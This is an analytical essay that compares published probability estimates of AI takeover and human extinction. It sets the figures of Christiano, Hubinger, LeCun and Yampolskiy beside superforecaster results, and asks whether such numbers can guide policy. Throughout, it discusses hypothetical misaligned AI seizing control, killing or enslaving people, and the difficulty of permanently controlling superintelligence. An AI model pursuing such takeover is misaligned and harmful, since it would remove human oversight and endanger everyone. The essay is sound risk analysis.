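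The news article *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying there is a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI will stop people from going about their lives normally, because they are dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. This estimate covers more than a successful takeover, since a failed attempt could also do enormous damage.

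| Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 1 year | Likely policies | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed | Significantly more than 10% |
| Death, enslavement or collateral damage from misaligned AI | 1 year | Likely policies | Perhaps 20% |
| AI takeover | 3 years | Full speed | About 50% |

These figures are reasonably consistent. A risk of 50% over three years, spread evenly, is about 21% a year, which is significantly more than 10%. But summaries can easily lose the differences. Wilkins's article begins by applying the coin toss to "the next year or so", and the claim under Wells's headline is that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most people in the room would die, which is a different claim because the most likely of many causes of death can still have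 a probability well below a half.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the chance of a much narrower event, that AI will kill every human within the next decade. Hubinger put it at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. This personal estimate was published in September 2026, during the reaction to Coxon's resignation. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, which is compatible with the estimate because most of a ten-year risk can come from systems that nobody has built yet.

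Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" is for extinction, so it doesn't show that he is less worried than Christiano, whose estimate is 50%. If Hubinger shared Maria's view that half of takeovers would end in extinction, a 10% risk of extinction would imply a 20% risk of takeover. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also puts the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

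### The case for low estimates

Superforecasters have usually given much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, so a takeover that left a million people alive would not have qualified. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at about 2%, more than five times their figure for extinction. A different group of superforecasters, who reviewed Carlsmith's premises in 2023, gave a 1% probability of existential catastrophe by 2070.

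These forecasters earned their reputations on questions with checkable answers, but their record on AI is less impressive. In the same tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. These errors are a reason to put less trust in forecasts that assumed slow progress, but they don't show that the risk is high. Very capable AI could still be safe, and the institute found that people who were more accurate about the near future were not consistently more or less worried about extinction.

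LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% rests on an argument about how people respond to new technology. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out his reasoning from a podcast interview. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter does. Countermeasures have followed earlier technological breakthroughs, and he thinks advances in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

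This is a good case against a sudden defeat by a single AI, but it gives less support to a figure as low as 0.01%. To reach that figure, someone who was 99% sure that countermeasures would keep up would also have to believe that the chance of catastrophe was less than 1% if they didn't. The argument also depends on the assistants being loyal to their users.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Roman Yampolskiy at the other extreme, with an estimate of 99.9%. Yampolskiy argues that controlling superintelligence permanently would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. But a safeguard that nobody can guarantee may still last a long time. At a constant 1% risk each year, the chance of at least one failure would be 63% after a century and would reach 99.9% only after almost 700 years.

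Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse hundreds of interviews from the same podcast. They identified 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, and compared each pessimistic one with each optimistic one. In 82% of the pairs, the same person could not have held both views. In the other 18%, the views seemed opposed but one person could have held both. The disagreements were mostly about what would happen and what would cause it, rather than about values or present facts. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

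Longer discussion may not resolve disagreements about AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical discuss it for weeks. Their median estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 remained far apart, at about 20% for the worried group and 0.1% for the sceptics. But when the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were about 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was about when harm would occur and how severe it would be, rather than whether AI was dangerous.

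### What the numbers can support

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can use physics to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable past events or accepted theory to base a calculation on.

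Forecasters can't easily learn from results either. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of takeover next year at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If we trusted both equally and the year passed without a takeover, our confidence in the second forecaster should rise only from 50% to about 52%. After ten such years it would still be only about 72%. A takeover would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late to be useful.

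Some of the beliefs behind the estimates are easier to check than the estimates themselves, so a forecaster who gives reasons is more useful than one who gives only a number. By the end of 2027, we should know whether Christiano was right to take superintelligence within a year so seriously, though a slowdown would make the result harder to judge. LeCun's view implies that defences will keep pace with AI attacks, and researchers can measure whether they do as both improve.

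AI Impacts says its survey disproved the earlier claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. It also argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that many fairly well-informed guesses may be better than one official's unstated assumption. It treats the figures as rough estimates and thinks they are a better reason for careful analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. It also considers whether researchers who write 5% might mean something closer to 0.01%, since few of them have practice with small probabilities.

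How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Testing powerful models before release would probably be worthwhile whether the risk of extinction was 1% or 10%. But suppose a long pause in AI development would eliminate the risk, and that we would accept up to a 3% risk of extinction to avoid the pause. The pause would then be worthwhile if the risk was 10% but not if it was 1%, and surveys and expert judgment don't yet give us much confidence about which figure is closer.
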